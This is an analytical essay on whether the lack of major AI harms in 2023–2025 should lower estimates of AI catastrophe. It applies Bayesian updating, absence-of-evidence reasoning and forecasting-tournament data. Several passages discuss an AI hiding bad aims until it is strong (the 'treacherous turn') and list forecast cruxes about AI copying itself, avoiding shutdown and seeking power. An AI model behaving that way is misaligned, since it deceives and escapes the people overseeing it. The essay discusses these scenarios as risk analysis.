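# What the muted AI harms of 2023–2025 say about the risk of catastrophe

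## The argument from missing harms

Some writers take the missing harms of 2023–2025 as a sign that AI is also less likely to cause a catastrophe. Missing harms are those that people widely feared for these years but that did not occur, or occurred on a much smaller scale. In 2023 and 2024, many people feared that faked videos would soon flood elections, that amateurs would build biological weapons with a chatbot's help, and that AI agents, which use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, would do serious damage. Little of this was visible through 2025.

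That larger danger is a catastrophe, which here means an AI-caused event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes control from it. Hardly any of the missing harms would have been catastrophes in this sense. A faked video that swings an election, for example, would leave humanity alive and in control. Anyone who uses the missing harms to estimate the risk of catastrophe therefore has to explain why their absence is evidence about that risk, and most of the dispute is about this step.

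### The fears and the numbers

In 2023, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Yuval Noah Harari were among the signatories of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in frontier AI research. Around the same time, hundreds of AI researchers and the leaders of the major AI companies endorsed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, attributes the alarm largely to a sense that AI was further along than most people had realised. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, told an MIT conference that AI systems would learn how to manipulate people from all the novels ever written and from Machiavelli. He added that machines unable to pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers" (Fortune, 2023).

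The extinction statement was a single sentence. It gave no date and named no smaller harm that would have to come first.

A catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom), is a person's or group's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by some date. According to the Wikipedia article *P(doom)*, the term began as an inside joke among AI researchers and became prominent in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. In a survey that year, AI researchers gave a mean probability of about 14% for human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger's figure is similar to the survey mean but covers a tenth of the time.

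Estimates differ in their definitions of catastrophe as much as in their dates. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported researchers' estimate of a more than 20% risk of catastrophe if nobody works to reduce it, but that estimate counts anything that causes more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A million deaths is about one in 8,000 people worldwide. A few quiet years are more direct evidence about this estimate than about Hubinger's, because a very bad cyberattack might reach the million-death or $100 billion threshold.

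### Four premises

Nobody seems to have published the argument step by step. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. The views that imply a high risk of catastrophe also predicted visible harms by 2025.
2. Those harms did not occur, or occurred on a much smaller scale.
3. The reason they did not occur will still hold for stronger AI.
4. Small harms and catastrophes share causes, so few small harms mean a lower chance of catastrophe.

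If the people with high catastrophe estimates never expected visible harm by 2025, its absence does not count against them. In the comments on a post at Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, one reader asked for a prediction about AI danger that had turned out false, ideally with a link. Another replied that they had no idea where to find one. They thought warnings about everyday AI harm had held up fairly well, while warnings about superhuman AI had no dates and so could not fail. The thread is weak evidence that no failed predictions exist. But the request was fair, because "AI will become dangerous" cannot have failed yet unless it comes with a date, such as "by 2025". Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that critics treat as a leading alarmist text, does not include an engineered super-virus in 2025, 2026 or 2027.

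The easiest part of the argument to check is whether the feared harms failed to appear, though the answer depends on whose fears are counted. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) dismisses extinction by 2030 but also says that AI is already causing harm, so his doubt about catastrophe does not rest on missing harms.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that whatever kept harms low will last. If harms were low in 2025 because models were too weak to help anyone build a weapon, they will rise when models improve. If they were low because few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, or because laboratory work is slow regardless of the software, those obstacles might outlast several generations of models. The record of harm would look the same in either case, so projecting it forward requires first finding out which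 explanation is right.

Small and large harms seem much more likely to share causes when people misuse AI than when an AI system takes control. A group that uses AI to make a pathogen might kill fifty people or fifty million with much the same skills and motives, so if there are very few small attacks, there are plausibly few attempts at large ones. But an AI system that waits to take control until nobody can stop it could do so without causing smaller incidents first.

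### Who makes the argument

Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter *Strange Loop Canon*, comes close to this argument in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He noticed that people who feared AI were calming down, and attributed this mainly to disappointment with GPT-5. But he thought "the lack of ill effects over the past year" might also have helped, given how steadily companies had been releasing new models, both closed and open. ByteDance, Zhipu, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had all released models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a common measure of scale. Many of these models had very limited safety training by the standards of 2023, and no "worldwide Pentagon hacks" followed. The open releases strengthen the point because anyone can download and run an open-weight model without the developer's controls.

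Krishnan suggests that the missing harms may have caused a change in mood, rather than offering them as a reason for a lower estimate, and he gives no probability. His own doubts rest on other grounds. He argues that people adjust to technology at human speed, that the world has no ready-made gaps for AI to fill, and that growth runs into limits of time, energy, materials and coordination. These arguments could support the claim that harms will stay muted. He also argues that people make technology safe as they build it, because nobody would drive a car that blew up every so often. That works well for harms that fall on the customer, but market pressure will not fix a model that helps its user make a weapon, because the model has done what that user wanted.

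Krishnan's essay ends with the modest claim that advanced technology does not inevitably lead to catastrophe. He bases this on the seventy years since 1955, when the mathematician John von Neumann warned of weapons that would make the globe "dangerously small" by 1980. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would agree, because they already think a catastrophe will probably not happen.

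The AI researcher Nathan Lambert appeals to missing harms more directly in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from April 2026. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and some commentators wanted limits on open-weight models before anyone could release an equivalent. Lambert answered that people had called open weights extremely dangerous in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and again in 2023 with GPT-4. Both waves of fear, he wrote, "came and went." Many had expected disinformation to make open release unacceptable somewhere between those two models, but Lambert thinks disinformation turned out to have other bottlenecks.

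Lambert gives a rough prediction, its failure and a reason for the failure, but he does not extend the argument to catastrophe. He is arguing against a general ban on open models, and he makes exceptions. He says image generators have already crossed a line by letting people make deepfakes of others without their consent. He also grants that attacks on computer systems are a far more tangible danger than the biological risks people attached to GPT-4, and that hacking ability may yet make some open releases "morally grey," so he does not assume that the missing harms settle these newer fears.

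*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), by Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis, sounds the most like a statement of the full argument. It sets the record of 2023–2025 against *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and says the record "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism of near-term existential catastrophe." A Bayesian update changes a probability according to how well each rival view predicted the evidence. But El Louadi's argument rests on missing precursors to catastrophe rather than missing harms. He finds no AI that keeps improving itself without human help or strategically pursues aims of its own, steps that must come before a catastrophe on the view he attacks. He thinks massive ordinary harms have already arrived, and lists more than 300 million jobs at risk and four firms in control of 90% of computing power. In his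 view, talk of extinction distracts from these harms.

Missing precursors are in one respect better evidence against catastrophe than missing harms. If a catastrophe requires self-improving AI, it cannot happen without that precursor, whereas it doesn't depend on harms such as election deepfakes having occurred first. However, *AI 2027*, by El Louadi's own summary, treats superhuman AI as likely by 2027, and the record stops in November 2025, before that date. He concedes that data through 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration, and he argues only that the probability of catastrophe is low in the near term.

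David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*), argues from another absence, that of a rapid take-off. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong," in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints with approval. He said those narratives had predicted that one leading model would improve itself, leave the others far behind and soon reach a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he saw several models with similar scores, companies leapfrogging one another, and each model developing its own specialities.

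This is a claim about the pace and concentration of AI progress, which don't reliably indicate how much harm AI is doing. AI-assisted crime could surge even if progress were slow and spread over many companies, and a rapid take-off could follow years in which little went wrong. Sacks even counts open models that offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost as good news, while people worried about misuse would count them as bad. He added that the race was "highly dynamic" and that the picture could change.

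Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser (not the Freethink essayist), went further, saying that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can do whatever people can do. Lovely asked some of the field's best-known worriers about such remarks for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, published in Obsolete. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the case for concern "isn't about imminence." Most of the people Lovely interviewed said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. That is a reason to lower an estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2030, but a much weaker reason to lower an estimate with no end date.

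Other published doubts rest on grounds other than missing harms. The forecaster Nathan Young reported that his own estimate had fallen from about 5% to perhaps 1%, figures he described as impressions. His reasons did not include missing harms. They included that human-level AI seemed further off, that revenue was spreading over many companies and so leaving governments room to act, that the public was coming to dislike AI, and that people have a long habit of predicting the apocalypse. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares the current 10% figure with failed predictions about war, such as the claim after 1918 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. That comparison relies on the record of past predictions, which would be the same even if AI had done enormous damage in 2024.

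### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The missing harms can be used to argue for a weak conclusion, that estimates of the risk of catastrophe should fall somewhat, or a strong one, that the risk is negligible. It is easy to argue for the weak conclusion and then write as though the strong one had followed.

The weak version requires only that visible harms by 2025 were somewhat more likely on the worried view than on the relaxed one, and that small and large harms share some causes. Consistency also supports it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how people who were not worried about AI became much more worried after trying a new model such as GPT-4. Someone who raised their estimate of the risk after a few weeks with a chatbot has little ground to insist that three fairly quiet years cannot lower it.

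The strong version works only if all four premises are close to certain. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might accept that it is zero if all four are true, and keep the 10% if any of them is false. If they are 80% confident in each premise and treat the premises as independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.8^4, or about 41%, and their estimate falls to 5.9%. With 95% confidence in each, it falls to about 1.9%, which is still a very large chance of losing much of humanity. These figures are only an illustration, because the premises are not really independent and a half-true premise would count for something. But 95% is a lot of confidence to have in the two premises that concern AI systems nobody has built yet.

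The main objection, which critics raised well before 2025, is that an absence of small harms is poor evidence about rare, enormous ones. The philosopher Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagines a future in which cars and military robots become safer as they become smarter. Anyone who still warns of disaster then has to contend with a history of alarmists "being repeatedly proven wrong." Those warnings were wrong, but disaster could still follow, because an AI with bad aims may cooperate while it is weak and strike once it is strong. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Scott Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), makes a similar point with an example that involves no deception. A doctor warns a patient against 100 mg of an untested drug, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. The patient takes each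 dose without harm, calls the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that someone who expects a thing to happen eventually and says "maybe it will happen now" has not made a failed prediction if nothing happens. One of his readers at Astral Codex Ten asked how high a dose the patient would have to survive, and how many times, before the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless.

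## How much the absence of an event can count as evidence

When a doctor says 1,000 mg of a drug is deadly and a patient takes 500 mg unharmed, probability theory can tell us how strongly this counts against the doctor's claim. The doctor first has to estimate how likely the patient was to be unharmed if the claim is true. If drugs that kill at 1,000 mg nearly always cause some illness at 500 mg, the patient's health is strong evidence that the doctor is wrong. If such drugs often cause no illness below the deadly dose, it is weak evidence. Likewise, how strongly the quiet years of 2023–2025 count against the claim that AI is very dangerous depends on how likely they were if that claim is true.

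### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once someone has made an observation O:

P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O)

P(H) is the probability of H before the observation, and P(O | H) is the probability of the observation if H is true. The philosopher Christopher Stephens (2011) derives the rule in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. The probability that H and O are both true equals both P(H | O) × P(O) and P(O | H) × P(H). Dividing these two equal products by P(O) gives the rule.

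With only two hypotheses, odds are easier to work with. The odds after the observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true.

Suppose someone finds two views of AI equally likely. The chance of a catastrophe is 30% on the worried view and 1% on the relaxed view, so their estimate is 15.5%. On the relaxed view, the chance of no major harm by 2025 was 95%. If that chance was 80% on the worried view, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84. The absence of major harm then lowers the probability of the worried view from 50% to 45.7%, and the estimate falls to 14.3%. If the chance of no major harm was only 30% on the worried view, the probability of that view falls to 24% and the estimate to 8.0%.

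| Chance of no major harm by 2025 on the worried view | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after no major harm | Estimate if there had been major harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 14.3% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 11.0% | 27.4% |
| 30% | 0.32 | 8.0% | 28.1% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how two people could start from the same estimate, accept the same record of harm and apply the same rule, yet end up at 14% and 8% because they disagree about what the worried view predicted.

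Even if the worried view had ruled out a quiet record, the estimate in this example would fall only to 1%, because the relaxed view also puts the risk that high. Anyone who wants to call the risk negligible needs some other reason to go lower. The example assumes that the quiet years are evidence only about which view is right. If they were also evidence that the worried view's 30% was too high, the example would understate the fall.

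### Why absence counts, and when it hardly does

Taken literally, the popular saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false. If a major AI disaster by 2025 would have made the worried view more probable, the lack of one must make it less probable. This is because the chances of disaster and no disaster add up to 100% on each view, so the view that gives a higher chance of disaster must give a lower chance of none. The philosopher Michael Strevens calls this the risk principle in *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008). It holds that an experiment that could confirm a hypothesis could also have disconfirmed it.

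Strevens was commenting on a paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thinks the saying survives because absence is often such weak evidence that ignoring it does little harm. Sober's main example is fossils. Finding a fossil of a form intermediate between two species is good evidence that they share an ancestor. But few animals leave fossils, and people find few of those that exist. If an expedition had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an intermediate form that really existed, not finding it would have a likelihood ratio of 0.999 for the form's existence. That is evidence against the form's existence, but it is too weak to justify changing one's mind.

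Stephens adds two conditions. First, somebody has to have looked, because a person who never checks the snow around a cabin will see no bear tracks whether or not a bear has come. Second, nobody can be removing the evidence. If a friend always sweeps the tracks away, clean snow is not evidence. An AI disaster that killed thousands of people would be hard to miss, so the absence of one easily meets the first condition. An abandoned poisoning plot, or a fraud whose victims never learn that AI wrote the emails, is much easier to miss, so a low count of small harms is weaker evidence than the absence of large ones.

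An AI preparing Bostrom's treacherous turn would hide the evidence, but that does not make an AI's good behaviour a bad sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* discusses an example of this mistake. At a congressional hearing in February 1942, a questioner pointed out to Earl Warren, then a senior California official, that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren answered that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because he believed that saboteurs were waiting to strike together. Yudkowsky replies that a secret network might well hold back, but that an absence of sabotage is more likely still if there is no network, so the absence was evidence against Warren's fear.

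Warren's reasoning is partly right, though, because quiet years can make a hidden danger more probable even while making danger as a whole less probable. Suppose we split the worried view's 50% evenly between a view on which dangerous AI blunders visibly first and a view on which it hides. The chance of a quiet record to 2025 is 30% on the blundering view and 95% on the hiding view, the same as on the relaxed view. After the quiet years, the blundering view falls from 25% to about 10%, the hiding view rises from 25% to 30%, and the relaxed view rises from 50% to 60%. The overall estimate falls from 15.5% to 12.5%.

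The size of the update is much harder to agree on than its direction. Strevens points out that the chance of missing a fossil depends on where the animal lived, what hunted it and how it might have been buried, and that scientists will reasonably weigh these differently. The chance of a quiet 2023–2025 on the worried view also depends on side assumptions, such as how soon models could do serious damage, whether safeguards would hold and how many people would try to get round them. Someone might have given models a 50% chance of being capable of serious damage by 2025, and put the chance of a quiet period at 65% if they were and 95% if they were not, which averages 80%. Someone who was sure in 2023 that models would be capable enough should use 65%, and the estimate in the worked example then falls to 12.8% instead of 14.3%.

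Strevens concludes that this kind of absence is not scientific evidence, because agreeing on the direction of an update is of no use without some agreement on its size. That seems too strict for anyone who has to decide now how much to spend on AI safety, since they have to assume some size for the update. But the argument does mean that a writer who announces a large update should say how likely they think the quiet years would have been if the view they reject were true.

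Matthew Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, defends arguing from absence even when nobody should have expected to find much. Brewer traces the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to the geologist Dugald Bell, whom a colleague quoted in 1895. Two years later Bell argued from absence himself, saying that if the sea had once covered the land, it would have left traces all over the country. His argument was strong because such traces should have been easy to find. Brewer is more interested in a harder case, which is when plate tectonics began. Many geologists think the rock blueschist forms only where one plate slides under another, and it is missing from the oldest parts of the geological record. Some geologists infer that there were no moving plates at the time. Others reply that the old blueschist eroded away, or that the early Earth was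 too hot to form it.

Brewer thinks treating the missing rock as evidence is worthwhile because it leads geologists to test these other explanations. The missing AI harms can be useful in the same way, even to someone whose estimate they barely change, because they prompt people to ask what kept harm low. But having a good reason to investigate a hypothesis doesn't yet justify believing it. The absence becomes stronger evidence only if the investigation rules out the other explanations.

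### Updates have to balance

Before an observation, a person can work out how they would update on each possible result. Weighted by how likely the results are, those updates must cancel out. Yudkowsky named this rule in another 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. In symbols, with E as the event that might or might not happen:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

In the version of the worked example where the worried view implies an 80% chance of quiet, the person puts the probability of major harm by 2025 at 12.5%. Harm would have raised their estimate from 15.5% to 24.2%, and no harm lowers it to 14.3%. The possible rise is larger than the fall because harm was less likely, and the two balance when weighted by their probabilities.

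It is therefore fair to ask someone who says the quiet years changed nothing how much an AI-assisted attack that killed ten thousand people in 2024 would have changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. If they had thought such an attack 20% likely, and it would have raised their estimate from 10% to 20%, its absence should have lowered their estimate to 7.5%. They can consistently stay at 10% only if the attack would not have changed their estimate either, or if they had thought it almost impossible. Yudkowsky's example of people breaking this rule is the priest Friedrich Spee's 1631 description of witch trials, in which a bad life was taken as proof of a woman's guilt and so was a good life, because witches pretend to be good.

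Joe Carlsmith noticed a milder version among people worried about AI. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he recalls overhearing one of them say five years earlier that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. Carlsmith, who is worried himself, objects that empirical evidence can't count only in favor of concern.

Most of his essay, however, is about people with low estimates. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will one day double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Someone at 1% who half expects to be at 3% after seeing the next few models should already be above 1%. Carlsmith uses his own estimates as an example of this mistake. He had published a 5% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then. Together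 these implied that if such systems existed, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate. He adds that people who find that an old number was careless should correct it, even if the jump makes them look like they were poor Bayesians before.

The same reasoning applies to sceptics who say they will worry once the case for catastrophe has passed peer review. Waiting for a good argument can be reasonable, since Eva and Hartmann (2018) show that, under certain conditions, the lack of an argument for a claim is a good argument against it. But a sceptic who sees a 10% chance that a paper in a leading journal will one day raise their probability of catastrophe to 1% should already put that probability at 0.1% or more.

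Abram Demski points out in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) that people can sometimes predict the direction of their own updates without breaking the balancing rule, which is sometimes misread as forbidding this. Someone who is nearly sure of a universal law should expect to grow slightly surer with each test, and a small chance of a complete collapse in confidence balances these likely small rises. In the same way, a worried person in 2023 could have expected their estimate to drift down a little by 2025, without having any reason to lower it in advance.

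An estimate of risk can also rise during a quiet period. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will pass a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death starts at 8%. If they travel the first mile and see no sign, they know there is a waterfall, and their risk rises to 10% even though the water has been calm.

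A long stall in AI progress would have been the reassuring sign, but none occurred in 2023–2025. Someone could therefore correctly treat the missing harms as evidence of lower risk and still end up with a higher estimate than they started with, because models kept improving.

### Three quiet years out of twenty-seven

Separately from the lack of major harm, the absence of a catastrophe in 2023–2025 slightly lowers any estimate of the risk up to a fixed date, because fewer years remain. Suppose the hazard rate, which is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before, is a constant 1% from the start of 2023 to the start of 2050. The chance of getting through all 27 years is 0.99^27, or about 76.2%, which leaves a 23.8% chance of catastrophe. After three years without one, 24 remain, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21.4%.

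This fall of 2.4 percentage points occurs only because fewer years remain. The hazard is still 1% a year, and the chance of a catastrophe in the 27 years from the start of 2026 is still 23.8%. The quiet years are evidence about the hazard itself only for someone who was unsure what it was. Someone might start out thinking that 1% and 10% a year are equally likely. Three years without a catastrophe had a 97% chance at the lower rate and a 73% chance at the higher one, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 43%. Three quiet years are the likely result even at 10% a year, a hazard almost anyone would call terrifying.

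If only stronger systems pose a substantial hazard, the absence of a catastrophe in the early years is almost no evidence about the later risk. A hazard of 0.01% a year through 2025 and about 1.12% a year afterward also gives a 23.8% chance of catastrophe by 2050. Three years without a catastrophe lower that figure by about 0.02 percentage points.

Carlsmith gives another of Grace's examples, in which someone plans a long drive for 3 p.m. but might have to cancel. As 3 p.m. approaches with the trip still on, their chance of an accident that day rises. It falls only once they are driving and have fewer miles left. People who expect AI to take control think the drive had not started by 2025, because models were still plainly too weak to overpower humanity. The assumption of a constant hazard fits misuse somewhat better, because a person can do harm with a model that could do little on its own.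 But stronger models would presumably raise that hazard too.

### The record of past alarms

People who dismiss AI risk often argue that earlier fears about overpopulation, global cooling or even coffee came to nothing, so the fear of AI will too. In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), Scott Alexander replies that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and al-Qaeda, and that an example of a false alarm shows only that false alarms happen. Coffee is also a doubtful example, because rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution and, as Alexander notes, people who organised in them did contribute to the French Revolution.

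He acknowledges a similar argument on his own side. Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. This story is weak evidence that superhuman AI is possible, just as the example of coffee is weak evidence that AI is safe.

Alexander argues that an example is weak evidence when someone picked it to support a conclusion. Armies can be better or worse in many ways, so a commentator who wants Russia to beat Ukraine will always find something, such as tanks, in which Russia is ahead. Hearing about the tanks should change almost nobody's mind. Similarly, someone who looks for a false alarm in history will find one whether or not AI is dangerous, so under Bayes' rule the example has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An alarm drawn at random from history would be better evidence,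 but Alexander thinks one random case would still count for little beside what people know about the danger itself.

A full count of past alarms would avoid that problem, but people can rely on it too heavily. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Alexander describes a security guard who comes to assume every noise is the wind and stops checking. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be right just as often. Alexander also describes a volcano with a one-in-1,000 chance of erupting each year. The queen promotes advisers who always say it will not erupt over those who study the lava and sometimes raise false alarms, until nobody at court studies the lava any more. Over 500 years, the chance of at least one eruption is about 39%.

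Alexander grants that a rule like "this will not destroy the world" may deserve 99.9% confidence. It is a mistake to raise that to 99.999% because several experts agree, when all of them were relying on the same rule. Similarly, five commentators who point to the same three quiet years have not supplied five pieces of evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *Rock is Strong*, is more favourable to such rules, because an answer that is almost always right is sometimes good enough. That is a fair defence of ignoring noises at a pillow shop, where a mistake means losing a few pillows, but it works less well when the one exception could kill most people alive.

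A better defence of the track record treats it as evidence about how reliable alarms are. Most people cannot assess the technical arguments about superhuman AI, but they can see that many well-informed people are frightened. How much this should worry them depends on how often such people are frightened of things that turn out to be harmless. Suppose that one new technology in a hundred threatens civilisation, and that experts always raise the alarm about those that do. If they also raise it for 2% of harmless technologies, an alarm means a 34% chance of real danger, but if they raise it for 20%, the chance is 5%.

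On this version, past false alarms are a good reason to give the present alarm less weight, but they do not show that AI is safe. Even the 5% chance is five times that for a randomly chosen new technology. Mueller's comparison with failed predictions about war is most convincing when read this way.

The defence needs an honest count of past warnings, however, which is hard to produce. The count has to include the warnings of mass death that came true, and Alexander thinks there have been plenty. It also depends on what AI is compared with, because AI will look safer among consumer products than among weapons. Warnings of human extinction can appear only as failures, since nobody would have survived to record a success. And the track record matters most to people with no other evidence, while someone who has studied AI systems closely may have better evidence about them.

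The AI warnings of 2023 are in one respect a much better sample than the warnings about coffee, because they concerned the same technology and often came from people who now warn of catastrophe. If those people had said major harm by 2025 was 90% likely, its absence would be a good reason to discount their next warning, but not if they had said 5%, because harm with a 5% chance should fail to occur about nineteen times in twenty.

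## What forecasters expected, and how far missing harms would move them

How far the quiet years count against people with high catastrophe estimates depends on how much harm those people had expected by 2025.

The public warnings of 2023 and 2024 are poor evidence of what forecasters expected. Few included both a date and a probability, and the people who feared a flood of fake videos were not always the people who feared extinction. Scott Alexander, for example, takes the danger of catastrophe seriously but published a sceptical post about chatbot propaganda in 2023. If the propaganda never came, that is no reason to trust him less about catastrophe.

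Forecasting studies are more useful, because participants had to give numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly political ones less than two years away) predicted dangers to humanity. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Yet *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the two groups often agreed about AI in the near term. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, earlier than either group expected. The groups' estimates of extinction risk therefore differed eightfold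 even though they expected fairly similar things in the next decade, at least about AI's abilities.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together eleven "concerned" participants, all researchers who worked on AI safety or knew AI well, and eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

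The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. An AI that took permanent control but left most people alive would not count, although it would be a catastrophe in the sense used in earlier sections. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to that kind of takeover.

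The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups also disagreed about a less extreme disaster, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, with medians of 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because at the end each group could describe the other's best arguments well.

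The participants then looked for cruxes, events that would change their estimates if they happened. They and the researchers came up with about 250 cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions to be forecast in ten minutes each and four to be forecast in about an hour each. Nearly all had a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did.

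### What the two groups expected by 2030

Six of the events are either harms of the kind people feared or signs that AI is becoming dangerous:

- Warning shot: an AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion of damage, within three days. (A warning shot in general is a harmful event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger in time for people to respond.)
- Escalating warning shots: AI causes an event that kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage within three days. Within three years of it, AI causes another that kills at least 100,000 or does at least $10 billion of damage within three days.
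- Cyberattacks: at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 rely on AI, and an outside breach of a computer system kills or injures at least 100 people.
- Election: AI changes or heavily influences the result of a democratic election, intentionally and without any human directing it to.
- Replication: an independent evaluator concludes that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild".
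- Shutdown: developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power by, for example, hacking, manipulating people or taking over a bank account.

The table gives the median answers that Rosenberg and colleagues report. "If yes" and "if no" are the estimated probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event does or does not happen.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | If yes | If no | Sceptics: chance of event | If yes | If no |
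|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | 17% | 32% | 22% | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (ten minutes) | 9% | 37% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (one hour) | 5% | 17% | 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% |
| Cyberattacks | 20% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Election | 2% | 20% | 20.9% | 0.3% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| Replication (one hour) | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
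| Shutdown | 30% | 30% | 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

Participants never stated the "if no" figures. The researchers calculated them from the other answers, with U for existential catastrophe and C for the event:

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

One concerned participant, for example, had an estimate of 30%. They saw a 20% chance that at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates by 2030, and said they would lower their estimate to 15% if that happened. This implies they would raise it to 33.8% if it did not.

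Each figure in the table is the median answer to one question, so a row does not describe any one person's beliefs. At most eight of the eleven concerned participants answered any of the ten-minute questions, which helps explain why both estimates for cyberattacks are 21% when the whole group started at 25%.

### How far a missing warning shot would move them

Even the concerned group thought a large AI disaster by 2030 was unlikely. The concerned group's median answers imply an 83% chance of no warning shot, and the sceptical group's imply 97%.

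The forecasts run to 2030, however, and the record of missing harms only to the end of 2025. If the risk of a warning shot was spread evenly from May 2023 to the start of 2030, the chance of one by the end of 2025 was about 7% on the concerned view and 1% on the sceptical view. The likelihood ratio for seeing none, concerned to sceptical, is then about 0.94. Anyone who expected stronger models to be more dangerous would put more of the risk after 2025, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

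The table also gives a rough idea of how much the concerned group should have changed its estimate. The group put the chance of a warning shot by 2030 at 17%, and its estimates of 32% if one happened and 22% if none did average out at 23.7%. Reaching the end of 2025 without one would lower that to about 23.1%, a fall of 0.6 percentage points. A concerned participant who said the lack of disasters had hardly changed their mind would therefore be right, given what they had predicted.

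Such large disasters may be an unfair test of the worried view. A wave of fake videos or AI-written scams could do a lot of damage without killing 10,000 people or costing $10 billion in three days, and some of the concerned participants may have confidently expected one. The study cannot rule that out. But the cyberattack question had a much lower threshold for deaths and injuries, and the concerned participants' median estimate was the same whether or not the event happened. Of the eight who answered it, two would have raised their estimates, three would have lowered them and three would have left them unchanged. Since they disagreed about which way AI-assisted cyberattacks should move their estimates, a lack of such attacks is hard to count as evidence against their view.

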